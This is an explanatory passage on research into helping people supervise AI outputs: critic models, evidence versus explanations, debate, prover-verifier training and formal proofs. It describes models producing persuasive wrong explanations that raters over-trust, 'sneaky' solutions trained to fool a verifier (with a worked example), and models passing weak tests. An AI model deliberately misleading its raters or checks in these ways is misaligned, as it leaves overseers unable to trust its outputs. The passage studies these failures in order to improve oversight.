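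CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors did, even though the people who planted them had tried to choose ones a critic would sometimes miss. But it reported more imaginary bugs and trivial problems. Contractors who started from its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone and made fewer false complaints than CriticGPT. They were not more thorough than CriticGPT, so the main benefit of adding a person was fewer false complaints.

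The researchers also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person read its critique, and in 24% of cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

The critic may have picked out answers that were worse to begin with, so the gap between 24% and 6% doesn't show how much the critiques improved people's judgement of a given answer. Both effects are useful to a developer, because a critic can direct raters to the answers most worth checking again. But about three-quarters of the critic's reports did not lead to a much lower rating, so raters would spend a lot of time on minor problems and false alarms.

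CriticGPT was based on GPT-4, and critics built on current models should find more errors. The balance between missed bugs and false alarms will still matter, because longer critiques tend to include more real problems and more imaginary ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best training data. They also didn't train a chatbot on the improved ratings, and warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

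### Explanations and retrieved evidence

Raters could receive a model's verdict and explanation instead of a list of possible errors, or they could receive just the evidence they need to reach a verdict themselves. Si and colleagues compared these kinds of help in a study of 80 people, who each judged 20 claims. The claims came from a game in which players try to fool one another, and half were false. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

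| Help provided | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

People had almost the same overall accuracy with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), compared with 59% without help. The explanation saved time, but when it was wrong, people who read it did worse than guessing. Many said that it looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled a claim about where a man had died and been buried false, then gave details that supported the claim.

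A more accurate model would make explanations look better on average without fixing this problem. At the rates in the table, people reach more correct verdicts with explanations than with passages if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would be right on 84% of claims with explanations and 78% with passages. But they would still accept 65% of its wrong verdicts with explanations, compared with 46% with passages.

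Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger, that raters might always defer to an AI assistant if a persuasive explanation "spoon-fed" them the answer. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help to see which cause this deference. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output.

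The main results come from 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker was right about 60.5% of them, and raters without help were right about 69.3%. Showing raters the search results and quoted evidence, but not the fact-checker's verdict, raised their accuracy to 73.3%. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right, and did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

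Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict as well did even better when the fact-checker was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and they did no better overall. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this overreliance. A verdict with only a confidence score also caused overreliance, while a verdict alone had no statistically clear effect of this kind.

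The benefit of showing raters only evidence is uncertain. It was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, but its p-value of 0.023 would not pass a strict correction for nine comparisons. In the later wave, with more experienced raters, evidence alone had no detectable effect, and showing the full output, including the verdict and confidence, made raters significantly less accurate. Raters who have learned to find evidence themselves may gain little from an assistant that finds it for them, but its conclusions can still mislead them.

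Jain and colleagues also divided the work between people and the fact-checker. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. When raters decided the 280 low-confidence cases by majority vote, accuracy rose to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they had evidence. Some of the added gain with evidence may come from practice, because those raters worked in a later wave. When experienced raters decided the same cases without help, accuracy was 90.3%.

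This division of labour saves human effort for the cases where it is most useful, but it fails when the AI fact-checker assigns high confidence to a false claim, because no person sees that claim.

### Debate

A one-sided explanation doesn't help raters find its weaknesses. In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

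*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy with questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading debates and 60% of the time without help, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on AI persuasion. Consultancy also improved their accuracy.

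Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive made model judges more accurate, but making consultants more persuasive made the judges less accurate, because consultants arguing for wrong answers gained the most. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) reports the same pattern with human judges, comparing AI debaters with more skilled human ones. If this holds generally, training a model to be convincing is much less dangerous when another model argues against it.

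*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, with 448 sessions of each. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0% and debate by 9.9%. Judges who were sceptical of the scientific consensus benefited less from debate.

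Jain and colleagues tested debate by showing raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. These raters did no better than raters without help. Si and colleagues' participants also saw arguments for both sides. This made them less likely to be misled when the model's own verdict was wrong, but less accurate when that verdict was right, because the model could argue convincingly for either side.

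In both these experiments, each side made its case only once and couldn't answer the other. Jain and colleagues' raters could also search the web, whereas the judges in the short-story experiments couldn't see the story and depended on the debaters for quotations. Debate may therefore be most useful when debaters can produce evidence that raters can't find.

### Training models to write solutions that people can check

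Developers can also make answers easier for raters to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems without this aim, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

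The researchers then trained a large model together with a much smaller one, the *verifier*, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. This is like training a reward model, except that an answer key decides which solution is better.
2. The large model learns two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
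3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and begin the next round.

The sneaky solutions became more subtle over time. One from a later round is about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution is clear and orderly, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, it concludes that the flatmates need four gallons instead of three and must pay $100 each instead of $75.

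Kirchner and colleagues tested the helpful solutions on 75 people, who made almost 16,000 judgements, about half of them on wrong solutions. People judged solutions from later rounds faster and more accurately. By the end, the solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. Because people saw both right and wrong solutions, greater leniency alone can't explain the improvement.

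The model trained this way was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model could avoid it by working out the answer in whatever way works best and then writing a separate solution for people to check.

Presentation can also mislead the verifier. In the first round, a very small model could use easily learned features to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly. A verifier could therefore score well by recognising the sneaky style without learning to find errors. This shortcut stopped working in later rounds because the two kinds of solution became harder to tell apart.

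The method needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tested it only on school maths. It is uncertain whether a model trained this way would also write medical or legal answers that are easier to check.

### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Some checks, such as running a program on a set of tests, avoid the problem of presentation because they don't involve the prose. But a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The function meant to protect "/safedir" would pass a test that used one file inside the folder and another in a folder with a completely different name. Wen and colleagues' experiment showed the danger of training a model on tests that are too easy.

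A machine-checked proof can cover every possible case. The author writes the claim and its proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that each step follows from the rules, so nobody has to judge whether the argument sounds right.

The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what its author intended. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly and writes the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer must also require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. Any conclusion about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3 is provable, because there are no such numbers.

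Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches the original question. This is often much less work than checking the proof, but only someone who understands the formal language can do it. Others must rely on a summary in ordinary language, and a clear, confident summary could hide a mismatch like any other error. One safeguard is to have a second person translate the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the summary. Another is to test the statement on cases it should rule out, such as the program that returns an empty list.
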